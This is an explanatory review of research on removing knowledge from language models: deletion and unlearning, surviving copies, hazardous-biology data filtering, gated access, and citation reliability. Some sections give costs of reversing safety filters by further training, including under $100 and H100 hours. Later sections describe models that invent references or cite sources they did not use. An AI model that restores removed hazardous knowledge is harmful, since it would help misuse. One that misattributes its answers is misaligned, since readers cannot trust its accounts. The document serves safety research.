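One remedy is to delete every entry that closely resembles the target, but this would also remove the entry for the seat of government, which states a separate true fact that an administrator may want to keep. Raeesi and Roed also suggest storing alternative names and wordings as pointers to a single record, so that one deletion removes them all. Neither remedy has results yet.

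### Deletion compared with unlearning

An ordinary model has no entry to delete, so researchers try to change its weights until it no longer shows the unwanted knowledge. They call this unlearning. The strictest standard, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, explain in their survey, is a model that is statistically the same as one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Retraining a large model for every request would cost far too much, so most methods adjust the existing weights to reduce a quantity such as

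$$J = \lambda_f L_f + \lambda_r L_r$$

Here *L*<sub>f</sub> falls as the model gets worse at the material it should forget, and *L*<sub>r</sub> falls as it gets better at the material it should keep. The two λ values set the balance between these two goals. The same weights store both kinds of material, so unlearning one author can damage what the model knows about others.

A model may also stop giving an answer while its weights still hold the knowledge. Xu and colleagues call this behavioural suppression, as distinct from removal. Suppressed knowledge often returns after further training, which need not be an attempt to recover it. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) examines the ordinary case, in which a user continues training on true facts that nobody asked to delete. It studies knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts, but companies routinely train language models further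 too.

Deleting a fact from a store avoids this problem if the fact was never in the weights, because further training cannot revive something the model never learned. Training can still teach the fact afresh if the new text contains it. Deletion also takes effect at once, and the administrator can check that the entry is gone. The main limitation is that somebody has to keep the facts out of the weights before or during training. A model that has already memorised them still needs unlearning after the documents are deleted.

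Knowledge can also be moved out of a trained model. *Knowledge Externalization* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with multimodal models, which process images as well as text. The method transfers knowledge of a chosen concept from the weights into an external memory token, a small learned component that the model can take as input. The model then shows that knowledge only when it is given the token. The researchers could also edit a token after the transfer and combine tokens to restore several concepts at once.

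This gives an administrator a reversible form of revocation for existing models. But the base model once learned the concept, so the doubt about suppression applies more to it than to an LMLM. The token works as a lock only if the knowledge stays hidden when someone trains the base model further without the token.

### Copies, caches and backups

A system may split a document into passages, convert these into lists of numbers for searching, cache frequent answers, and write summaries to an agent's long-term memory. Xu and colleagues warn that information can survive in any of these places after someone deletes the original.

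Removing a record from the search index seems to be the easier part. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) deleted records from five systems that search by comparing lists of numbers. In 270 trials, none of the systems returned a deleted record among its top 40 results. The researchers waited two to five seconds before searching the slower systems again, so the deletions were not always instant.

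They also argue that deleted records leave an "echo", because the search results shift after a deletion. This evidence is weaker, because removing the best match always changes the list of results, whether or not the deleted record still has any influence. As a control, they deleted a similar record from outside the original top results, which would naturally change the list less. To isolate a lasting influence, they would have to compare the database after deletion with one that never held the record.

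*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that systems usually forget by lowering the priority of old memories, which the right query can still retrieve. Some systems let users delete a memory, but summaries computed from it earlier can survive, and these are harder to deal with. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a system that tracks which stored items derive from which memories, so that a deletion can reach those items too. It has to handle summaries of several memories carefully, because deleting a whole summary would destroy information that nobody asked to remove. The system blocks deleted memories from search results and rebuilds its index only after more than 100 have accumulated.

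An operator who restores a backup from before a deletion also restores the deleted record, even much later, unless the operator has kept a list of deletions and applies it again. Operators have less control over copies at other companies. Xu and colleagues point out that a company's acknowledgement of a deletion request does not prove that its copy is gone.

Leftover documents also interfere with corrections. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ERASE, a system that deletes or rewrites other entries whenever a new document arrives. On questions about changing news and conversations, ERASE raised accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points over ordinary retrieval, so adding the correct document was evidently not enough while older ones stayed in the store.

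### Facts that follow from what remains

Even if an operator deletes every copy of a record, other records may still reveal what it said. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *MemCut*, using 456 invented secrets in agents' long-term memory. In one example, a user asks an assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the wife of the company's chief financial officer. The assistant deletes the message that says so, but other messages show that the company hired the firm, who owns it, who her husband is and what his job is. A reader can recover the secret by combining them.

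For each secret, the researchers marked every minimal set of messages that together imply it. Let *D* be the messages that state the secret directly, 𝒮 the collection of minimal sets, and *X* the messages that the system deletes. The deletion succeeds if

$$D \subseteq X \quad \text{and} \quad X \cap S \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every } S \in \mathcal{S}$$

The system has to delete all the direct statements and at least one message from every set. A secret had about 16 sets on average, but they overlapped, so deleting three well-chosen messages was typically enough to remove at least one from each set.

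Zhang and colleagues tested five memory designs with four models. They first asked about each secret through the system's own search, and then gave the same model all the surviving evidence directly. In the simplest design, which stores each message separately, deleting the direct statement of a secret reduced correct answers through search from 91–95 percent to 57–60 percent. Given the surviving evidence directly, the models still recovered 96–99 percent of the secrets. An administrator who checks a deletion by questioning the assistant can therefore conclude that a secret is gone when the remaining records still reveal it.

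Deleting more messages reduced recovery, but only partly. The researchers used the user's request to find 20 related messages and had a model choose ten to delete. Across all designs, 39 to 76 percent of the secrets could still be recovered. Ten deletions could have been enough for every secret, but the 20 candidates included only about half of the relevant evidence because the search favoured messages that resembled the request. In a smaller test with 60 candidates and still ten deletions, recovery fell by a further 12 to 24 percentage points.

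The secret about the hired firm shows why the wider search matters. Two messages supported each link in the chain, so the system had to delete both messages for at least one link to break the chain. With 20 candidates, it found and deleted one message for each of two links, which left the chain intact. With 50, it found and deleted both messages about the marriage, and the secret could no longer be recovered.

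These recovery rates are close to a worst case, since an outsider would rarely have the relevant messages already picked out. The researchers also planted the evidence in the conversations, so the results don't show how often real records reveal secrets. When they do, removing a secret may mean deleting contracts and company filings that the user still needs.

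## Can hazardous knowledge be left out of the weights and lent only to trusted users?

A developer can keep a model from learning much about a hazardous topic by removing text on it before training. The model can still use such text if somebody puts it in the context window. A company that runs the model on its own servers could therefore keep the text in a database and let only vetted users access it. This works best when the text is hard to find elsewhere. If the text is public and anyone can download the model, leaving the text out of training mostly just delays misuse.

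### Removing the text before training

Data filtering means removing documents or passages on a topic before a model trains on them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering out biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each on 550 billion tokens, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered.

Their filter has two stages. The researchers first used another model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. The first stage searches every training document for these terms and keeps any that contain fewer than two. About 92 percent of documents passed. The rest go to a classifier, a small model that uses the whole text to predict whether a document contains unwanted material. For example, a leaflet about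 washing vegetables might contain "pathogen" and one other listed term, and the classifier should keep it. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

The stricter of their two versions skips the classifier and drops every document that the term list catches, which removes 8 to 9 percent of the total. The milder version uses the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens, which contain more specialised text.

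The researchers measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that are harmless but serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. One asks which viral vector, a tool used in gene therapy, can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent on the original set, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues kept only 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answers alone. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which they present each answer to the model separately and compare the probabilities it assigns.

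On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model, but Circuit Breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of text on the unwanted topic, lowered scores even further. Filtering caused no apparent loss on tests of everyday reasoning, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

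### Tamper resistance

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further. Tamper resistance is how much further training it takes to undo a safeguard built into the weights. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on the kind of biology text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier safeguards.

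As with unlearning, harmless further training can restore suppressed knowledge. When the researchers continued training on Wikipedia articles, models protected by Circuit Breaking soon regained the biology knowledge, which had been suppressed but was still in their weights. The filtered models' scores did not change because those models had little to regain.

The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, because someone who can run a hundred steps can easily run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP questions and data cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy.

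Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Models trained without toxic text have not been consistently safer, and some were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, while a model can be rude without any precise knowledge.

### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether filtered models could use the missing information when it was supplied in the prompt. They took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well when the abstract was in the context window.

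This follows from general reading ability. If a passage reports that a committee met in Lisbon, a model can answer a question about where the committee met without having read about it before, because it has learned from many other texts to match a question with the sentence that answers it. The filter removed fewer than one in ten documents, and the rest were enough for the model to learn this skill. LMLMs use the same skill when they copy a date from the database. Removing documents seems unlikely to produce a model that reads well about everything except virology.

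Circuit Breaking did impair reading on the unwanted topic. Filtered models with this added safeguard resisted answering even when the passage contained the answer, although no model still resisted when it was both trained further and given the passage. The safeguard would also hinder trusted users entitled to the text. Circuit Breaking works through small sets of added weights, so a provider could in principle leave them out for such users.

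The test is easy because each abstract made its question trivial. It shows that a filtered model can find and repeat a stated fact, but not that it could weigh twenty papers against each other, or notice what a paper leaves out, as well as a model trained on the field. The open-book scores may therefore understate how much ability a filter removes and overstate how much a database restores.

### A database for trusted users

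The open-book result is a problem for a developer who releases a model's weights, because anyone can connect the model to a search tool and it will read what the search finds. O'Brien and colleagues expect this to provide limited extra help, since a person could run the same search.

O'Brien and colleagues propose, in a footnote, that a provider that keeps the weights on its own servers could connect its model to a database of dual-use knowledge only when serving a trusted user. For example, a vaccine laboratory would get answers based on the database, while an anonymous user would get only the filtered model.

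More commonly, the hazardous material is in the model's weights, and the model refuses to share it with most people. Those refusals can fail if a user finds the right wording. A filtered model without access to the database has little to reveal, however the user words the request.

How much protection this gives depends on who controls the weights and who can get the text:

| Weights | Hazardous text | What filtering achieves | What a gated database adds |
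|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Public | Some delay | Almost nothing |
| Open | Private | Protection for as long as the text stays private | Control by the owner of the text, but not over the model |
| Closed | Public | Little for a user to extract from the weights | A ready-made collection for trusted users |
| Closed | Private | The same, and most users have no text to supply | Real control over who can use the knowledge |

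If a model's weights are open and the text filtered out of its training data is public, a user can give the model the missing documents or train it on them. Filtering may still stop people who lack the skill or patience to do so. If the text is private, the protection lasts as long as the owner keeps the text secret. A single leak would end it permanently, because nobody can recall the copies of the model already downloaded.

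If the weights are closed, the provider decides which tools the model has and can keep hazardous pages out of its search results. But a user can paste a published paper into the prompt, and the filtered model will read it, so the provider would also have to screen what users submit. Restricting access to a database of public papers withholds only the work of finding and organising them, since users can get the papers elsewhere.

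A gated database is most useful when the weights are closed and the text is private. The provider can record every query, withdraw a document or end a user's access. The main weakness is that a trusted user can copy the answers and pass them on. Much of the hazardous knowledge that people would like to restrict is also already public.

### Finer filters and larger models

The *Deep Ignorance* models are small by current standards, so it matters whether filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026) studied this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to keep it out of the models while keeping their knowledge of biology.

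The researchers filtered single tokens as well as whole documents, because a document on another subject can contain a few sentences that teach what the filter is meant to remove. OpenAI's GPT-2, for instance, learned some basic French from short quotations in English web pages. Removing every document with such a passage would throw away a lot of useful text.

In their method, a classifier marks each token as medical or not. As in an LMLM's training, the loss leaves out the marked tokens. The model still reads the medical tokens when it predicts the words around them. In a stricter variant, called removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

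Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a slowdown in learning:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}(\ell)}$$

Here *C* is the computing power used to train the filtered model and *ℓ* is its loss on medical text. The denominator is the computing power an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. Both slowdowns were greater for larger models. The largest filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology.

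The 7,000-fold slowdown applies to learning medicine from general web text. Somebody who wanted to restore the knowledge would train on medical text directly, so the figure doesn't show how much harder restoring it would be. Rathi and Radford also tested this direct training, and compared filtering with RMU, a leading unlearning method. At 1.8 billion weights, a model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model as a model treated with RMU, while a model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many.

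Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combine filtering with active suppression in *DETER*. While a model trains on filtered text, they insert updates that make it worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model's loss, a billion-weight model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as one trained with filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues added false biology documents to the training text, but this gave no convincing improvement over filtering.

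### What it costs to restore the knowledge

Filtering is already common in models trained on biological data. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The open version of ESM3, a protein language model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences much as other language models learn from text, and researchers use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein.

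Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured how well this safeguard works in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. One test compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory results, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. Filtering therefore had a larger effect on the larger models, and almost all of that effect was on viral proteins.

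Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the 3-billion-weight model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. These figures exclude finding and preparing the data, but most of the relevant protein sequences are public.

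Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone who already had a suitable dataset could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100. If that is right, almost any attacker with the data could afford to do it, even though the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues reported are a strong result compared with other safeguards. Most of the remaining protection comes from the difficulty of getting the data and the skill needed to use them.

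The evidence is mixed on whether recovery becomes proportionally harder as models grow. Larger models needed further training equal to a smaller share of their original training in Rathi and Radford's experiments, but a larger share in the protein study. Part of this disagreement may be because Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more data, while the protein models all trained on the same amount.

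The protein results also have limitations. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between sizes. About three quarters of the largest model's loss in predicting viral sequences came from one family, the retroviruses. The tests measure how well a model predicts protein properties, and nobody has established how these scores relate to the ability to cause harm. The researchers also warn that filtering may work less well for protein models that retrieve related sequences when making predictions, for the same reason it fails the open-book test.

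### Tiered access to biological data

Controlling the data becomes more important if computing power is cheap. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what an AI system could learn from each kind of data. Most biological data would stay at level 0, without restrictions.

| Level | Kind of data | Access | Examples of safeguards |
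|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data | Open, with optional monitoring | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses of animals, plants and similar organisms | Managed | Access logs, limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Traits of animal viruses, such as which hosts they infect | Accredited users | Hardware keys, watermarks |
| BDL-3 | Traits of human viruses, such as how easily they spread | Approved uses | Secure research environment |
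| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening in advance | Secure environment with stronger identity checks |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to the data instead of downloading it, and only results that pass a check could leave. OpenSAFELY in England already handles health records this way. For the most hazardous data, the weights of any model trained on it would also stay in the environment, since someone could otherwise use them to take the knowledge out.

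The proposal covers only newly created data. This matters because, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), nobody can recall high-risk data once they reach the open web. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write clear rules that also apply to private companies. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues included these protections because some American committees that control genetic data have taken months to decide and given obscure reasons. They would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak, when fast sharing can save lives.

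More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on biological data in general, according to the paper. Axios reported that they had endorsed a particular framework, which the paper does not claim.

The levels are based on the assumption that a model needs closely related data to gain an ability. In particular, Bloomfield and colleagues assume that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone. They note that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and that the levels would need revision if this works widely. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for targeted controls. When they filtered out only some virus families, a model with 650 million weights became worse mainly at those families and learned little about them from the others. Restricting data on a few families could therefore limit what models learn about them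 with little harm to other research.

### Trusted access to models

Companies already restrict some models to vetted users. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use its main models for biology, and asks about their work and intended uses. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a less restricted service for selected institutions, which OpenAI assesses partly on their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards can obstruct legitimate researchers.

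OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, in April 2026 and provides access to it separately. Users must go through a trusted-access programme, and their role determines what they can use, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*. In May, OpenAI began sponsoring vetted outside developers who use the model for pandemic preparedness, as Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*.

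Others have proposed similar rules for the whole field. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, want developers to give only validated users access to tools that add to biosecurity risks. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose three levels of customer checks, modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. They argue that filtering requests by content works poorly in biology because software cannot yet reliably predict what a new protein will do, a prediction that customer checks do not require.

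These schemes control who may use a model, or who may use it with fewer restrictions. The proposal by O'Brien and colleagues would instead give everyone the same model and control access to text. It would need similar checks on users, and it would fail in the same way if someone untrustworthy gained access to a vetted user's account. Its advantage is that the model everyone else uses would hold less of the hazardous knowledge.

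It also requires a developer to filter the training text for the hazardous subject, and there is little public information about this. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content but did not say precisely what they removed or how well it worked. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more detail about one model, whose developers filtered out duplicates, unnecessary personal data and sexual content, and left filters for individual harms to future work.

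### Lending a part of the model

A database can supply facts, but it may not replace the skill that comes from training on a subject. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a way to lend that skill too. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of a model, one for every restricted subject. A layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

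where *h*<sub>in</sub> is the layer's input, *E*<sub>1</sub> is the shared core, and the other *E*<sub>i</sub> are the modules. The switch *m*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if a part is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. When the model trains on a virology paper, the program always adjusts the virology module but adjusts the shared weights only some of the time. Much of what is specific to virology therefore ends up in the module. A provider could switch it on for a vaccine laboratory and off for everyone else.

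The researchers tested this on a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. With a module off, the model was about as weak in that subject as one trained on filtered text, even after a little further training. Covering the combinations of access they tested took five training runs with filtering and one with GRAM. The two methods gave similar results in models of up to 5 billion weights.

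When the researchers labelled only half of the training text by subject, GRAM left the model with less knowledge of the restricted subject than filtering did. They measured this knowledge as a compute ratio, the share of its training that an ordinary model needs to predict text on the subject equally well. The ratio was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, probably because GRAM's modules also absorbed much of the unlabelled text on their subjects.

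A developer could delete the restricted modules before publishing a model's weights, but the model could still read hazardous text that a user supplied. Modules also give the provider less precise control than a database, because the provider can switch off virology as a whole but cannot withdraw a single paper. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a restricted subject from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. They have not tested GRAM on the largest commercial models, and they do not know whether the subjects would stay separate after the training that turns a model into a chat assistant.

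## Do citations and search logs let people check an answer?

People can inspect an answer's citations and search logs even when the model's weights also contain the facts, whereas revocation and gating depend on keeping the facts out of the weights. But the cited pages often don't support the answer, and few people open them. A log of an agent's searches gives an auditor more evidence than citations do, but it can't prove that the agent used what it found.

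A citation works only if the source exists, the source supports the sentence, the model drew the sentence from it, and a reader checks it. These conditions can fail separately, though people often treat them as one. A link may lead to a real page that doesn't support the sentence, or to one that supports it but that the model didn't use to write it.

### Precision and recall

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of how well sources support an answer. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they belong to. Each sentence counts as one statement. Every sentence about the outside world needs a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another.

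Suppose a search assistant writes five sentences about an invented bridge and attaches four citations:

| Sentence | Citations | What the pages contain | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931 and is 420 metres long. | 1 and 2 | The year on page 1, the length on page 2 | Yes |
| It carries two railway tracks. | 3 | The number of tracks | Yes |
| Engineers replaced its cables in 2009. | 4 | A report on repainting in 2009 | No |
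| About 30,000 people cross it every day. | None | | No |
| It is the oldest bridge on the river. | None | | No |

The citations fully support two of the five sentences. Page 3 supports its sentence alone. Pages 1 and 2 each support only half of theirs, but Liu and colleagues count such citations as correct when the pages together support the whole sentence and no single page does. Page 4 doesn't count. This gives

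$$\text{recall} = \frac{2}{5} = 40\% \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1+2}{4} = 75\%$$

A system that cites rarely but carefully has high precision and low recall. One that attached every page on the web to every sentence would have high recall and low precision. Neither figure measures truth, since a claim without a supporting citation may be true and a cited page may be wrong.

In the first measurement, in early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that write answers, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. Human judges found that, on average, citations fully supported 51.5 percent of the sentences in the answers (recall), and 74.5 percent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision).

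### Does the source exist?

A model without search writes a reference the way it writes any other text, so it can produce a plausible title for a paper that doesn't exist. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an early finding that GPT-3.5 invented 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 invented 18 percent. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports that more recent work found rates from 11 to 57 percent in commercial models. Asking for fewer references doesn't seem to help. *GhostCite* (2026) compared requests for 10, 20 and 30 references in 13 models and found no consistent difference, which suggests that the models haven't learned enough of the literature.

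Invented references are also hard to spot by eye. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes audits that found them in conference submissions after several expert peer reviewers had missed them.

Search reduces invented citations but doesn't eliminate them. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 23,000 web addresses from ten systems with search. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 percent of links were dead and 3 to 13 percent were invented. Some of the "invented" pages may have existed but never been archived. The systems tested are also fairly old and include models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

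Two of the ten were deep-research systems, which run many searches and write a long report. Google's had the highest rate of made-up addresses in the test, at 13.3 percent, while the rate for OpenAI's was 3.5 percent. Most of the dead links from OpenAI's system had once worked. Rao and colleagues suspect that this system cites only pages it has visited, whereas other systems may let the model generate an address that only looks right.

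Dead links are easier for developers to fix than the other failures, because a program can test a link. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-testing tool and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool gave no clear result for another 10 to 20 percent of links, often because a site blocked it, but most of these pages turned out to exist. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged.

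### Does the source support the sentence?

Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models 130 research questions and had them search the web and write reports with citations. A program fetched each cited page, and a language model judged whether the page supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. The researchers calibrated this judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions. For the 11 commercial models, more than 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the facts only 39 percent of the time for the weakest of these models, GPT-5 Mini, and 77 percent for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.5.

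More searching made the citations worse. The researchers varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models and measured how often the cited page supported the facts:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The researchers think that a model given many pages mixes up which fact came from which page. However, their scoring may exaggerate the problem. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the scoring program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the model may not have meant it to cover. If deeper searches lead to longer passages between citations, this rule could account for part of the decline in citation accuracy. The judge also counted a fact as unsupported when it was uncertain whether the source supported it.

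The software around a model also affects citation accuracy. *ReportBench* (2025) found that 79 percent of citations from OpenAI's deep-research system, which used the model o3, matched their source, compared with 31 percent for o3 alone. The questions and scoring differ from those of Onweller and colleagues, so the two sets of figures can't show whether citations have improved since 2025. Neither set covers answers without citations. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested four search engines that write answers and found that 8.8 percent of 2,848 answers had no citations.

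For news, the best evidence comes from human judges. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, as the German broadcaster DW reported. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31 percent, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

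These rates count whole answers, so one bad source among several can fail an answer. The judges also work for organisations that compete with AI assistants for readers. Hiding the assistants' names prevents favouritism between them, but not a general tendency to judge AI harshly. An earlier BBC round, in February 2025, found significant problems in more than half of the answers. A Polish research organisation has since repeated the study with similar results, as Markowska (2026) reported in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości*. The EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

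Local news may be harder still. Every day for a month, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for Québec's five most important news events and explicitly requested the exact address of an article for each. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that 311 of the 839 links led to an actual article, and 142 of those articles matched the chatbot's summary. These results rest on one person's judgement and cover one province.

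### Did the answer come from the source?

A model may answer from what it learned in training and then cite a retrieved passage that agrees, which researchers call post-rationalisation. The citation can be correct, since the cited page does support the answer. But the model didn't get the answer from that page, so correcting the page may not change the answer.

Researchers detect this by changing the source and checking whether the answer changes. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this with dates and other numbers. Suppose a model answers that Napoleon was born in 1769 and the retrieved passages give that year. The researchers would change 1769 to, say, 1795 in every passage and ask again. The model relied on the passages if it now answers "1795" and on its weights if it still answers "1769". The researchers discarded cases where the question itself contained the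 number.

The test is easy to get wrong. Its first version changed only the body of each passage, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still contained the original year. A model that took the year from the title seemed to be answering from memory. Fixing this roughly halved the measured rates of answering from memory.

Abbas and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights. With the fix, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of each model's answers came from memory. Within one family, this share generally rose with model size, and Llama-3.1-8B had the highest share of the six. In the four largest models, 89 to 100 percent of the answers from memory still included a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages.

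The rates depend on how far the new date is from the original. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model answered from memory 4.6 percent of the time when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, and 16.3 percent of the time when they moved them by more than a century. A model that has read a passage may reasonably reject an absurd date in it, so the test can count good judgement as a failure to use the source. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave both the passage's date and the date it knew, and said the source seemed wrong. A reader would probably find that more useful than either date alone.

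Abbas and colleagues also tested a way to detect, without having to change any sources, when a model had answered from memory and added a citation afterward. They used software that checks whether a passage supports a sentence, and it did no better than chance. They say a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so there is no mismatch for the software to detect. This is convincing for ordinary use, but in their experiment the edited passages contradicted the answers from memory and the software missed the contradiction, so some of the failure must be due to the software.

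The best of the tested detectors compared the probability the model gave each answer with and without the passages, but more than half of their warnings were false. Such a detector mainly measures whether the model can produce the right answer without the passages, and a model that can do so usually still repeats the answer in the passage. The 7-billion-weight model could produce 220 of the answers without passages, but in 191 of those cases it gave the altered number when the passages were included.

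Another test adds words from a model's answer to a different passage to see whether the model then cites that passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) introduced the test, and Khan and Bhuyan repeated it with better controls in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026). They asked a 7-billion-weight model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered "Heath Ledger" and cited a passage about him. They then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a passage about a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

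The citation moved this way for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3 percent on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents did no better, although the experiment might not have detected a change of less than about seven percentage points.

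This is good evidence that a model may choose a citation by matching words. It is weaker evidence about where the answer came from, since the model may have taken Ledger's name from the right passage and then cited the wrong one. The altered passage also contained part of the answer.

### Do readers open the links?

Pew Research Center tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. These users clicked a source in an AI summary in 1 percent of visits to pages with such a summary, according to the study as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent when there was no summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which reports the same 8 and 15 percent, cautions that such data can't show that the summaries caused the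 difference.

People seem to check chatbots' sources somewhat more often. In a user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT's users engaged most with the references, with a click rate of about 12 percent. Users were mostly satisfied with the answers, even from systems with less accurate references. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. People may overstate how often they do this.

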